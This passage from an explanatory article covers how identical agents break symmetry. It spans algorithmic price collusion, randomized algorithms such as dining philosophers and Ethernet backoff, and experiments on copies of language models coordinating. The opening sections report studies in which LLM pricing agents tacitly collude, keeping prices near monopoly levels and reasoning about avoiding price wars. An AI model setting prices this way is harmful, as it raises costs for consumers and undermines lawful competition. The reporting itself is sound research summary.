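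Every agent had instructions to maximise long-run profit. One version of the prompt also included an instruction to "not take actions which undermine profitability". The other included encouragement to try risky experiments and a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the one-round equilibrium. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

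Fish and colleagues then examined the agents' notes for signs that they expected retaliation. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. A model's stated reasons can differ from what drives its choices, so the researchers tested whether changing an agent's written plans changed its prices. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. This raised its price by about 5% of the monopoly markup on average, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

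The agents' prices also followed each other. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to cut its own in the next round, and the response faded over several rounds. The response was stronger with the prompt that produced higher prices. This pattern is consistent with punishment, though the agents may also have been adjusting to lost sales.

A seller would have trouble predicting the results of two further experiments. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits, which should weaken the threat of future punishment, prices barely changed and the agents wrote more about price wars. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the main test with the first prompt and GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The table shows average results from the last 50 rounds, with the profit gain calculated here from the reported profits.

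| | Price | Profit per firm | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-round equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.6 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, told to prefer early profits | 1.69 | 28.3 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, profitability prompt | 1.79 | 27.2 | 43% |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 | 100% |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 with the undercutting prompt but earned less. Its average price was well above its median of 1.72, so a few runs with very high prices probably lost many sales. The more capable agents did not return to competitive prices, but they didn't reliably reach the monopoly price either.

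Later studies found that small differences between agents or prompts can greatly affect prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), identical patient agents raised prices by 22% when they ran on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% on a more recent closed model. Prices rose less when the two agents differed. A simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the one-round equilibrium and almost down to cost.

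In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.1 with the two prompts from Fish and colleagues. A warning worked less well in this study, reducing prices but leaving them above the equilibrium. Subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the equilibrium, and a competitor that entered the market at random had the strongest effect. The two studies used different models, so a seller can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

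### Doubts about the experiments

Critics argue that the Q-learning results are weak evidence about real markets. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, argues that the programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds at typical settings, which would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. The critics also point out that both firms have to use the same algorithm, with the same settings and the same list of prices, and start at the same moment. In their view, this suggests that the firms would need an explicit agreement, which is already illegal.

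High prices can also result from faulty experimentation. Suppose two identical programs test prices in the same order at the same time. Each collects data only on what it earns when both charge the same price, not on what it would earn by undercutting. In the pricing game above, they would record only the scores 2 and 1 and choose the high price. They behave like superrational twins, but only because they lack information. Klein cites simulations by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which a different learning algorithm reached high prices this way. The effect occurred only when demand was not too noisy, because noise makes the programs' experiments diverge.

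Calvano and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well, because their programs responded to forced price cuts and priced almost competitively when they had no memory. The objection about time is stronger. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but the poor cross-play results show that much of this training would not carry over to a new rival. The programs relearned quickly, but even a tenth of the original training time is tens of thousands of rounds.

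Language models largely avoid the problem of training time, since Fish and colleagues saw them charge high prices within 300 rounds. The agents also don't have to be identical, because both charged more than the equilibrium price even when one had the profitability prompt and the other had the undercutting prompt. But the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more, so a firm may be tempted to choose a more aggressive prompt than its rival's.

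Whether language models would do this outside an experiment depends partly on how many sellers use similar agents. Fish and colleagues note that sellers can now share ready-made prompts, so competitors could end up with the same instructions without planning to. Real markets also have more products and competitors, and less regular demand, than the simulated ones. The German study remains the best evidence that pricing software can raise prices in practice, but it doesn't involve language models.

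### The law on algorithmic collusion

Competition law mainly targets agreements between firms, but there may be no agreement when two programs learn to keep prices high. The US Justice Department still expects firms to understand their pricing software. In May 2026 remarks quoted by Fish and colleagues, department official Daniel Glad said, "'The model did it' is not compliance."

In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that existing law can go further, because tacit collusion between algorithms counts as a tacit agreement and courts could order firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices directly. Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators could also demand a copy of a pricing program and test how it responds to a price cut, which they cannot do with a human manager.

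A ban on programs that punish price cuts would be harder to design. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who worked on collusion without threats, says in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". The ban would not cover the faster rival in the example above, because it never punishes anyone and only responds with the price that earns it the most.

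## Randomization and its alternatives

Two identical robots can get past each other if each tosses its own coin. Suppose each goes north on heads and south on tails, and both toss again after every collision. They choose different directions with probability 1/2 in each round, so they need two rounds on average. The chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is 1/1,024.

Once the robots have passed each other, they should stop tossing. If they meet every day and toss afresh each time, they will always collide in half of their rounds. If each robot keeps the wall it had when they first succeeded, they can expect to lose only one round, however often they meet. Haller and Crawford (1990) analysed repeated games between players who want the same outcome in *Learning How to Cooperate*, including examples in which precedents help the players coordinate and continue to do so. In the fifteen-round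 must-differ game that Mu and colleagues gave to language models, two agents that randomize until they first succeed and then repeat those choices would average about 70 of the 75 points.

Keeping partial successes matters even more in larger groups. If eight agents each pick one of eight jobs at random, and all of them pick again after any clash, they need about 416 rounds on average. But if agents that have a job to themselves keep it, and only the others pick again from the remaining jobs, the average falls to about 4.4 rounds.

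The coins also need to be fair and independent. If both robots go north 90% of the time, they pass in only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of rounds and need 5.6 rounds on average. If the tosses aren't independent, the robots may never pass. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a deterministic formula that starts from a number called a seed. Two robots that use the same formula and seed get the same tosses and collide in every round, even though each robot's own tosses look random.

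### Electing a leader by chance

A larger group can use chance to pick one member, who then assigns jobs to the others. Itai and Rodeh's *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* describes a 1981 algorithm for a ring of n identical computers, each of which can send messages to the next. All the computers are active at first.

1. Each active computer becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number of active computers.
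2. Each candidate sends a message around the ring. Every computer counts the messages that pass, so they all learn how many candidates there are.
3. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several candidates, only they stay active, and if there are none, nothing changes. In both of these cases, the computers return to step 1.

With two computers, this takes two phases on average, like the coin tosses in the corridor. A very large ring needs only about 2.44, because the expected number of candidates in each phase is one, however many computers are active. But each phase takes longer in a larger ring, since messages have to travel all the way around.

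The computers must also know n, or they can't tell when a message has gone all the way around. Itai and Rodeh show that identical computers can't reliably work out n unless they already know it to within a factor of two.

### The dining philosophers

Agents that share equipment face a similar problem. In a puzzle by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat and can pick up only one at a time. If they all pick up the left chopstick and wait for the right one, none of them ever eats.

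Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that no deterministic program is sure to prevent this if the philosophers are identical and have no central coordinator. Suppose they act in order around the table, each taking one small step per round, such as lifting a chopstick. If they all start a round in the same state, they all end it in the same state. So if one of them ever held two chopsticks at the end of a round, they all would, but there are only enough chopsticks for half of them.

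In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, each hungry philosopher tosses a coin to pick a side, waits for the chopstick on that side and lifts it. If the other chopstick is free, the philosopher takes it too and eats. If not, the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. Sooner or later, two neighbours will both pick the side away from each other. Neither has then claimed the chopstick between them, and there is at least an even chance that one of the two soon eats.

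The table therefore avoids deadlock with probability 1, even if an adversary who has seen all the past tosses decides who acts next. Such arguments are easy to get wrong, and Lehmann and Rabin admitted that they had gone through several incorrect proofs first.

A randomized algorithm that eventually avoids deadlock may still take a long time to do so. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM (a program that checks randomized algorithms), quotes a later result by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for a chance to act, somebody eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. This guarantee still allows a 26% chance that nobody has eaten after 130 time units.

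Lehmann and Rabin also showed that the algorithm could starve every philosopher but one if the order of turns was unlucky. They fixed this by having neighbours signal when they are hungry and record which of them ate last. A philosopher may not pick up a first chopstick if the neighbour who shares it is hungry and ate less recently. Under this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability 1.

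### Backing off after a collision

The early Ethernet connected office computers through a single shared cable. If two computers transmitted at the same time, they garbled each other's messages, and if both tried again after the same delay, they would collide again. Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, therefore had each computer wait for a random time before retrying and double its average wait after every further collision.

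In the version that became standard, a computer that has had c collisions waits for a random whole number of time slots from 0 to 2ᶜ − 1. Here is one possible run with two computers:

| Collisions so far | Possible waits | A's wait | B's wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | They collide again |
| 2 | 0 to 3 | 2 | 2 | They collide again |
| 3 | 0 to 7 | 6 | 3 | B transmits, and A hears this and holds back |

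The chance of another collision falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, so three more in a row happen only once in 64 times. With a fixed choice between two slots, they would happen once in eight times, but the wait would be shorter.

The doubling also helps computers adjust to the number of them waiting. If Q computers are waiting, the best rule is for each to transmit in a given slot with probability 1/Q, as in the leader election. The probability that exactly one transmits is then (1 − 1/Q)^(Q − 1), which is 50% for two computers and about 37% for many. No computer knows Q, but frequent collisions suggest that it is large.

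Randomization worked well here because each collision wasted little time. A slot lasted 16 microseconds, while a message of 4,096 bits took more than a thousand microseconds. Metcalfe and Boggs calculated that with 256 computers always waiting to transmit, the cable would still carry useful messages 98% of the time. If each message took only as long as a slot, this would fall to about 37%. *Ethernet Basics* notes that modern cabled networks rarely need this mechanism, but that wireless networks still have to manage collisions.

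### When tossing a coin is a bad idea

Identical robots in a matching game succeed half as often when each tosses a fair coin, so a robot should check whether it needs to match or differ before it randomizes.

Retrying also doesn't help if the first collision is a disaster. Suppose two cars are waiting at a one-lane bridge, and in each round each car goes with probability p, until at least one goes. They crash with probability p/(2 − p), which is one in three if each flips a fair coin. If p is 5%, the risk falls to 2.6%, but it takes about ten rounds on average before either car moves. They would do better to randomize over something harmless, such as when to creep forward a few centimetres while watching each other.

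When one role is better than the other, an agent may gain by refusing to toss a coin. Suppose the north wall of the corridor is a shorter route, worth 5 points to the robot that takes it, while the south wall is worth 2. If both robots toss coins until they differ, each earns an average of 3.5 when they pass. If A tosses but B always goes north, they still pass in half of the rounds, and B earns 5 each time they do. If A also always goes north, they never pass.

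Metcalfe and Boggs recognised the same temptation on their cable, where a computer could take over by not lengthening its waits. The designers controlled all the machines, so they were able to prevent this with low-level software in each one.

### Randomizing to stay unpredictable

In the corridor, the robots randomize only to break the symmetry between them. They can stop once they differ, and they lose nothing by showing each other their coin flips. In matching pennies, a player randomizes to leave the opponent nothing to exploit. A player who stops randomizing, or reveals a coin flip before acting on it, gives the opponent a chance to win.

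The right odds depend on the opponent's payoffs, which many players find counterintuitive. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a version of matching pennies in which one outcome is worth much more to the player who wants to match. With walls as the actions and prizes in dollars, one of the games looks like this:

| Unequal matching pennies | B north | B south |
|---|---|---|
| A north | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
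| A south | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In the Nash equilibrium, A goes north only half the time, even though the $80 prize makes north look attractive, because those odds make north and south equally good for B. B goes north one time in eight, and A earns $18.75 on average. If A always went north, B would always go south, and A would get $10.

Foster gave games like this to six language models. When the models could reason before answering, they chose the equivalent of north for A in at least 95% of replies, as 96% of people had in an earlier experiment. In many replies, the models worked out the equilibrium correctly and then picked a single action anyway. One model noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and chose an action.

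### Can language models toss coins?

A language model gives each possible next word or word fragment a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt can therefore answer differently, but the probabilities of their answers may be far from the ones the task needs.

Foster tested this separately by telling models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. With equal probabilities and no time to reason, Gemma 4 chose the letter named in the instruction 75% of the time, and Nemotron 3.5 chose it 81% of the time. Two copies of Gemma with this bias would pass each other in at most 37% of rounds. Reasoning made the choices less random. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies, even when its stated probability was only two thirds.

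A model can also choose each action half the time overall without randomizing. In a version of Foster's game where neither action was better, Gemma, as player A, chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Each action got half of the choices because Foster had put each one first equally often. Two copies with the same prompt would have made the same choice every time.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found similar failures with more than two options. When they asked a Qwen3 model for a random number from 1 to 100 without letting it reason first, it always answered 42. They also asked Gemini models to guard one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who always picks the least guarded server would succeed 75% of the time against a perfectly random guard, and 97% to 99.9% of the time against these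 models.

The bias can depend on minor details. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several models produced nearly fair coin tosses in one language but strongly favoured one side in another.

Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helps only a little. Gu and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 10. The results became somewhat more even but never matched the requested distribution, and at the highest settings the models often failed to give a usable answer.

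Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Gu and colleagues compared how two versions of the model OLMo 3 pick random digits. The assistant version gave one digit a 69% probability, while the raw version gave no digit more than 14%. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) also found that raw models were more random in games such as rock-paper-scissors.

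Showing a model its earlier choices evens out the totals but tends to make it alternate. When Foster did this with equal probabilities, five of the six models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Two copies that started at the same wall and alternated like this would again flip from side to side together.

*Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) reduces the bias by having the model accept or reject a proposed result instead of producing one directly. But this decision still has to be random.

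### Random numbers from outside the model

An external source of randomness works much better if each agent gets its own numbers. When Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code, the models called a standard random-number function without setting a seed. The system that ran the code apparently started from the same seed each time, so every run gave the same "random" result. Telling the models to use the current time as a seed helped the more capable ones, but the bias could return if several calls happened almost at once, as they would when two robots meet in a corridor.

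The models did well when Gu and colleagues put a random number in the prompt. Converting that number into a choice is ordinary arithmetic, such as going north if it is below 0.5. Even a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could do this reliably when choosing among ten digits.

Foster instead gave the models a tool that returned a fresh random number. In the task with stated probabilities, the average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less, which is close to what perfect randomization would produce in a sample of that size. But in matching pennies, the models could decide whether to use the tool, and Gemma used it in 98% of decisions when the prizes were balanced and only 7% when they weren't. With the tool available, an opponent could still earn 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against four of the six models. The gains against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, were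 too small to distinguish from zero.

A designer who needs two copies to differ should therefore draw a separate random number for each copy outside the model and make sure the copy acts on it. But a designer who can do that could just as easily assign each copy its own wall instead of randomizing.

### Other ways to break the tie

The table compares remedies for two identical robots in the corridor. The success rates are for a single meeting in which everything works as intended.

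| Remedy | What it needs | Success | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | Separate sources of randomness | 50% | The robots share a seed, or can't afford a collision |
| Fixed roles | Labels that both robots know and can link to walls | 100% | Two robots with the same label meet |
| A global ordering of resources | Shared numbering and a reservation system | 100% | Both robots get the same reservation |
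| Turn-taking | An agreed first turn and a shared record | 100% | The robots lose count |
| A convention, such as "keep right" | The same rule in both robots | 100% | Robots with opposite rules meet |
| Three rounds of random proposals | A communication channel and honest robots | 94% | Both insist on the better role |
| A public signal | A device that gives each robot a part | 100% | The device breaks, or a robot ignores it |

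Fixed roles are the simplest remedy if one company controls both robots, but somebody has to ensure that robots with the same role never need to pass each other. The labels also have to specify who does what. Yuan and colleagues found that merely calling two copies of a model "Leader" and "Follower" didn't make them act differently.

A global ordering is a standard way to prevent deadlock. If every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered of their two chopsticks first, a philosopher who holds one can only be waiting for one with a higher number. The numbers rise along any chain of waiting philosophers, so the chain can't close into a circle. In a corridor with a narrow two-section stretch, both robots would have to reserve section 1 before section 2, whichever way they were going. The robot that gets section 1 goes through, and the other stays out. But this works only because the reservation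 system never gives a section to two robots at once. If the robots only had to choose a wall, a rule to take the lower-numbered one would send both to the same wall.

Turn-taking is fairer when one role is better than the other, but a mistake can have lasting effects. If the robots swap walls at each meeting and one counts an interrupted meeting that the other ignores, they will choose the same wall every time until one corrects its count.

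If identical robots run the same deterministic program and send their messages at the same moment, both will propose north, then both will offer to go south, and so on, so talking won't make them act differently. Talking helps if they make random proposals and agree to follow the first pair that differs. With one round of proposals, after which each tosses a coin to choose a wall if the proposals match, they pass 75% of the time. With three rounds, this rises to 94%, because most of the clashes now happen between messages instead of between robots. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) found a similar difference between one and three rounds in a test with language models.

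### Signals that assign parts

The economist Robert Aumann developed a general theory of shared signals in 1974. In a correlated equilibrium, a device picks a combination of actions at random, with odds that everyone knows, and tells each agent only its own part. No agent can gain by disobeying if the others obey. Let P(a, b) be the probability that the device tells A to play a and B to play b, and let u be A's payoff. For every instruction a and every alternative a′, A's side of the condition is

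Σ P(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all of B's actions b. B has to meet the same condition.

A traffic light at the one-lane bridge is a familiar example. Half the time it shows green to A and red to B, and half the time the reverse. A car with a green light knows that the other has a red one, so it earns 5 by going and nothing by waiting. A car with a red light earns 2 by waiting and loses 10 by going. Neither car has a reason to disobey, so each gets the same average payoff as it would from taking turns.

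Private instructions can sometimes do even better. Suppose the road is wide enough for two cautious drivers to squeeze past each other:

| Wider road | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

An ordinary traffic light gives each driver an average payoff of 4.5. If the drivers randomize independently in equilibrium, each waits two thirds of the time and averages about 4.67. A device could instead choose with equal probability among "A goes, B waits", "A waits, B goes" and "both wait", and tell each driver only their own part. A driver who is told to wait doesn't know whether the other will go. Waiting gives an average of 4 and going gives 3.5, so the driver obeys. A driver who is told to go knows that the other is waiting, and so obeys too. Each driver then averages 5.

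Not every public signal can separate identical agents. If two robots in the corridor see the same coin land heads, they have learned the same thing and are still symmetric. They need a rule such as "on heads, the eastbound robot takes the north wall", which works only because they are travelling in opposite directions and both know which way is east. But with that knowledge they could use the same wall assignment every time, so the coin only helps them share the better wall fairly.

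A traffic light avoids this difficulty by showing different colours to different roads. In effect, the engineers who installed it assigned the drivers their roles in advance. If the power fails, drivers lose those roles and need another rule for who goes first.

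## Experiments with copies of the same language model

Two copies of a language model are almost symmetric agents. But the software that runs them draws each word at random, and their prompts may differ in a name or a player number. Either could lead the copies to act differently, and in 2026 several groups tested whether this happens.

### One round without messages

Sinishaw and colleagues had thirteen models play two-player games against copies of themselves, with two to ten actions per player. The copies played one round and couldn't send messages, but they were told the other player ran on the same model. Each copy received the payoff table and gave a probability for every action. The researchers then calculated the average payoff from the two sets of probabilities.

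Their scale runs from −1 for the worst joint outcome in the payoff table to 1 for the best. A score of 0 is the joint payoff in the worst Nash equilibrium where both players use the same strategy. In the corridor, the only such equilibrium is for both robots to toss fair coins, so a score of −0.5 would mean that they pass each other 25% of the time instead of 50%.

Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B, whose weights are free to download, scored below −0.5 in must-differ games but above 0 in matching games. In the corridor, two copies would score this low if both favored the same wall and each chose it more than about 85% of the time.

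Two commercial models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, did far better. Gemini reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in three types, including the prisoner's dilemma, and at least 0.86 in the other four, including the must-differ games. In the corridor, a score of 0.86 would mean passing 93% of the time.

This result is better than copies with identical prompts could achieve. If they share one set of probabilities, they pass at most half the time in the corridor, and extra options don't let them score above 0 in games like it. Something must have distinguished the copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player index to break the tie, but also that they queried the copies "as Players 1 and 2". Those labels, or the way the payoff table showed each copy which payoffs were its own,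 probably gave the copies different roles. The experiment would then show that some models can use such a role and others can't, not that copies can differ by reasoning alone.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) offers weaker evidence that player labels matter. It had models play a matching game in which each player prefers a different option. In eleven of twelve pairings, the models settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favourite. But that option was also listed first, so the models may have been responding to the order of the options rather than the player labels.

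Sinishaw and colleagues also tested the downloadable models in two teams of two or three agents each. When the agents had three actions to choose from, most of the models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The commercial models might have done better, but testing them in teams would have cost too much.

### Language models as dining philosophers

Agents that play more than one round can recover from a bad start. Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave five copies up to 30 steps in the dining philosophers problem, where each philosopher needs both neighbouring chopsticks to eat. At each step, each copy could take the left chopstick, take the right one, put down what it held, or wait. A run counted as a deadlock if all five chopsticks were held but no copy had two, or if the steps ran out before every copy had eaten enough.

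| Model | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they act in turn |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random legal moves | 13% | 0% |

When all the philosophers acted at once, random moves led to fewer deadlocks than any of the models did. But each deadlock rate comes from only 20 or 30 runs. GPT-5.2's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%, and the rate for random moves from 5% to 30%, so those two may not differ. The other four models clearly deadlocked more often than random moves did.

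Taking turns solved the problem for most models, as it does in the corridor. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.5. In most of its failures, the philosophers held on to single chopsticks or waited until time ran out. Claude spent about 36% of its actions waiting in failed runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in successful runs.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then looked for ways to help Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed most often. Meals per step are totals for the whole table.

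| Change from the basic set-up | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before taking a chopstick | 0% | 0.28 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours | 5% | 0.59 |
| An ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |
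| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

These tests were also small, so even with no deadlocks in 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 16%. But the drop from 90% is far too large to be due to chance.

Under the ordering rule, philosophers with even numbers took the right chopstick first and those with odd numbers took the left one first. Philosophers 0 and 1 then reach for the same chopstick, and the one that misses it waits with empty hands, so the five can't all end up holding one chopstick each. The rule helped because it tied each copy's first move to its number. In the basic set-up, every copy already had its own name, but the copies still deadlocked 90% of the time.

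In a single round of messages, all the copies write before they read anything, so they may all change their plans in the same way. With three rounds, a chance difference in one round can affect the next before any copy picks up a chopstick. The copies followed their announced plans 76% of the time, so they were using the messages.

One round of messages can be enough if they contain the right information. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent broadcasts a string of random bits. If all the strings differ, the agents can rank themselves by any agreed ordering of strings, and this ranking determines each agent's role. The copies of Gemini could also exchange messages, but they had no such rule for assigning roles.

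The paper is inconsistent about the advice to wait. Its methods section and the printed prompt both include an instruction to sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a chopstick. But the results section attributes the low number of meals to an "asymmetric rule" that left philosopher 0 with less to eat. The prompt contains no such rule, so the 0% most likely measures the effect of irregular waiting, which also explains the low number of meals.

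### When prediction helps

Yuan and colleagues tested copies on tasks where they sometimes had to differ and sometimes had to match, whereas the philosophers only had to avoid acting alike. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table, without sending messages. In the dividing task, a copy got a target only if the other chose a different one. In the sharing task, both had to choose the same target in the same step. The copies' prompts differed only in one line, which called one copy the leader and the other the follower.

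The team compared several ways of reasoning, with 150 runs of each task. With plain reasoning, a copy considered the situation and picked the most useful action. With partner prediction, it predicted the other's next choice, responded to that, and compared its earlier predictions with what the other had actually done. In the third method, which the team calls Theory of Scene, each copy checks whether the roles already divide the work and whether a target needs one agent or both. It then works out a division of the work for both agents and does its own part, without predicting its partner. For example, if the balls are listed as red, blue and green and each needs one agent, the leader might take red and the follower blue. If each ball needs both, they both start with red.

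| Method | Dividing | Sharing | A mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 41% | 97% | 57% |
| Partner prediction | 73% | 87% | 54% |
| Reading the division from roles and task | 99% | 100% | 99% |

In the sharing task, the copies predicted each other correctly about 91% of the time, but they had less need for prediction there because plain reasoning already succeeded. In the dividing task, where they needed it more, only 34% of predictions were correct in the first step and 31% in later steps, so seeing the partner's past choices didn't make predictions more accurate.

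A wrong prediction can still help the copies divide the targets. A copy that avoids the target it expects its partner to take can choose from up to seven others, and randomness in the model's output often leads the copies to different ones. The same randomness is harmful in the sharing task, because when several targets seem equally obvious, each copy guesses separately and the guesses may differ.

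Advice to predict others reduced deadlock to 5% among Hasan and BusiReddyGari's philosophers, but prediction made Yuan and colleagues' copies worse at sharing. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the philosophers had to act differently from one another, and prediction helped with that kind of task in both studies. The philosophers' prompt also told each copy to choose an action that avoids conflict even if its neighbours reason similarly, and to consider waiting if everyone was likely to reach for a chopstick at once. The study didn't test prediction without this extra advice, which may account for much of the improvement. The philosophers could also wait, whereas the robots in the corridor could only choose between two walls, and two robots that reason to the same depth always choose the same one.

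The harm to sharing also depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues repeated the tests with three others:

| Model | Dividing, plain | Dividing, with prediction | Sharing, plain | Sharing, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 41% | 73% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93% | 87% | 83% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45% | 60% | 71% | 71% |

Simple prediction made sharing worse for only one of the four models, and made it better for GPT-OSS-20B. But two more elaborate methods, meant to infer the partner's intentions or hidden strategy, clearly reduced success at sharing for every model except Gemma. Agents that read the division from the roles and the task succeeded at least 96% of the time with every model, in all three kinds of task.

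Prediction also failed in a test where five copies shared a resource, such as a fish stock, that regrew between rounds. The copies had to keep it from collapsing for twelve rounds. The resource lasted for 27% of that time on average with plain reasoning and 32% with partner prediction. Yuan and colleagues found that copies which expected the others to take a lot treated this as a reason to take more themselves, so even correct predictions could lead to a collapse. With the third method, the copies divided the sustainable harvest by the number of agents, and the resource lasted for 85% of the time.

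### A label and a rule

Yuan and colleagues also found that, to break a tie, copies needed both labels to tell them apart and a way of turning those labels into a division of work. At temperature 0, where the model's output has almost no random element, copies that reasoned plainly never completed the dividing task on the table, even when one was labelled the leader and the other the follower. Copies that used the third method but had identical descriptions succeeded in only 0.7% of runs. With the same method, they succeeded in 93% of runs when each had a bare index, "A0" or "A1", and in 100% when they had the leader and follower labels.

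Randomness helped much less than the label did. With identical descriptions, raising the temperature to 0.7 increased success to only 13%, and raising it to 1.0 brought no further improvement.

The copies can also receive different inputs. With plain reasoning, showing the second copy the list of targets in reverse order raised success at dividing from 41% to 95%, because each copy started at the top of its own list. Success at sharing fell from 97% to zero for the same reason. With the third method, the copies still succeeded in 99% of dividing runs and 93% of sharing runs. They often sorted the targets by name, which gave both copies the same order whichever list they saw.

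Having the two copies use different methods can work nearly as well as giving them a rule. When the first copy reasoned plainly and the second predicted its partner, they divided the targets successfully in 97% of runs. Two plain reasoners or two predictors succeeded less often, as the parity rule for reasoning depth suggests. But when the first copy predicted and the second reasoned plainly, they succeeded in only 74% of runs, so the roles evidently affected which copy gave way.

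### Conventions that seem natural

Copies should match each other most easily when they can rely on the same habits. Hayler and colleagues tested this with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn on a light as a signal without losing points. Both players gain 10 points if Bob guesses correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't. Alice can also give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can instead quit for a small reward.

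If the players have agreed that light means cat, they earn 10 points every time. But light could just as well mean dog, and if Bob uses the opposite code, they lose 10 points. Players who have never met should therefore remove the wall and accept a guaranteed 5 points.

Language models often signalled anyway. Google's Gemini 3 Pro recognised that the choice was arbitrary but still decided that turning on the light usually means cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called it a "natural convention" that light means dog. Gemini used its code consistently enough to do well when paired with a copy of itself, but the code didn't help it with other models.

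GPT-5.2 did worse when it knew that its partner was a copy, even though a copy should find the same code natural. As Alice, it removed the wall in about 75% of cases when it knew nothing about its partner. When it knew that its partner was the same model, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases and otherwise turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Two smaller models that had nearly always removed the wall also became less cautious. Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models behave as if they had a consistent idea of what is natural, although they don't.

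Every model in Sinishaw and colleagues' games had information that it was playing a copy. There was no comparison group without this information, so we can't tell whether it contributed to the high scores.

Newer models are not always more careful. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 6% to 11% of cases. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning effort, but removed it in 74% of cases at high effort. Smaller models such as GPT-5 mini did worse with more reasoning because they more often imagined a convention that their partner would share.

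### The narrow tunnel

Hayler and colleagues' narrow-tunnel task requires two agents to take different roles. They start at opposite ends of a short tunnel and have to swap places. Both fit everywhere except on the middle square, so one has to wait while the other goes through. They move at the same time and lose a point for every turn they take.

Agents that chose each move as they went almost always managed this. GPT-5.2 failed in one of 50 runs with a copy of itself, and Grok 4.1 Fast failed in none. The task specified each agent's role, and the agents had several turns to resolve a clash.

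The models did worse when they had to write a complete program for both agents before the game. The two halves of one program failed to get past each other in 7% of games. Halves from two programs that the same model had written separately failed in 20%, and halves from programs by different models failed in 17%.

A likely explanation is that each program fixes which end goes first. One may send the left-hand agent through first and another the right-hand agent, so a pair of different programs either blocks the middle or waits forever. Claude Opus 4.5's programs never failed when paired with themselves, but failed in 67% of games when paired with each other. That figure comes from only three pairs of programs, so it is very imprecise.

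### Shared principles

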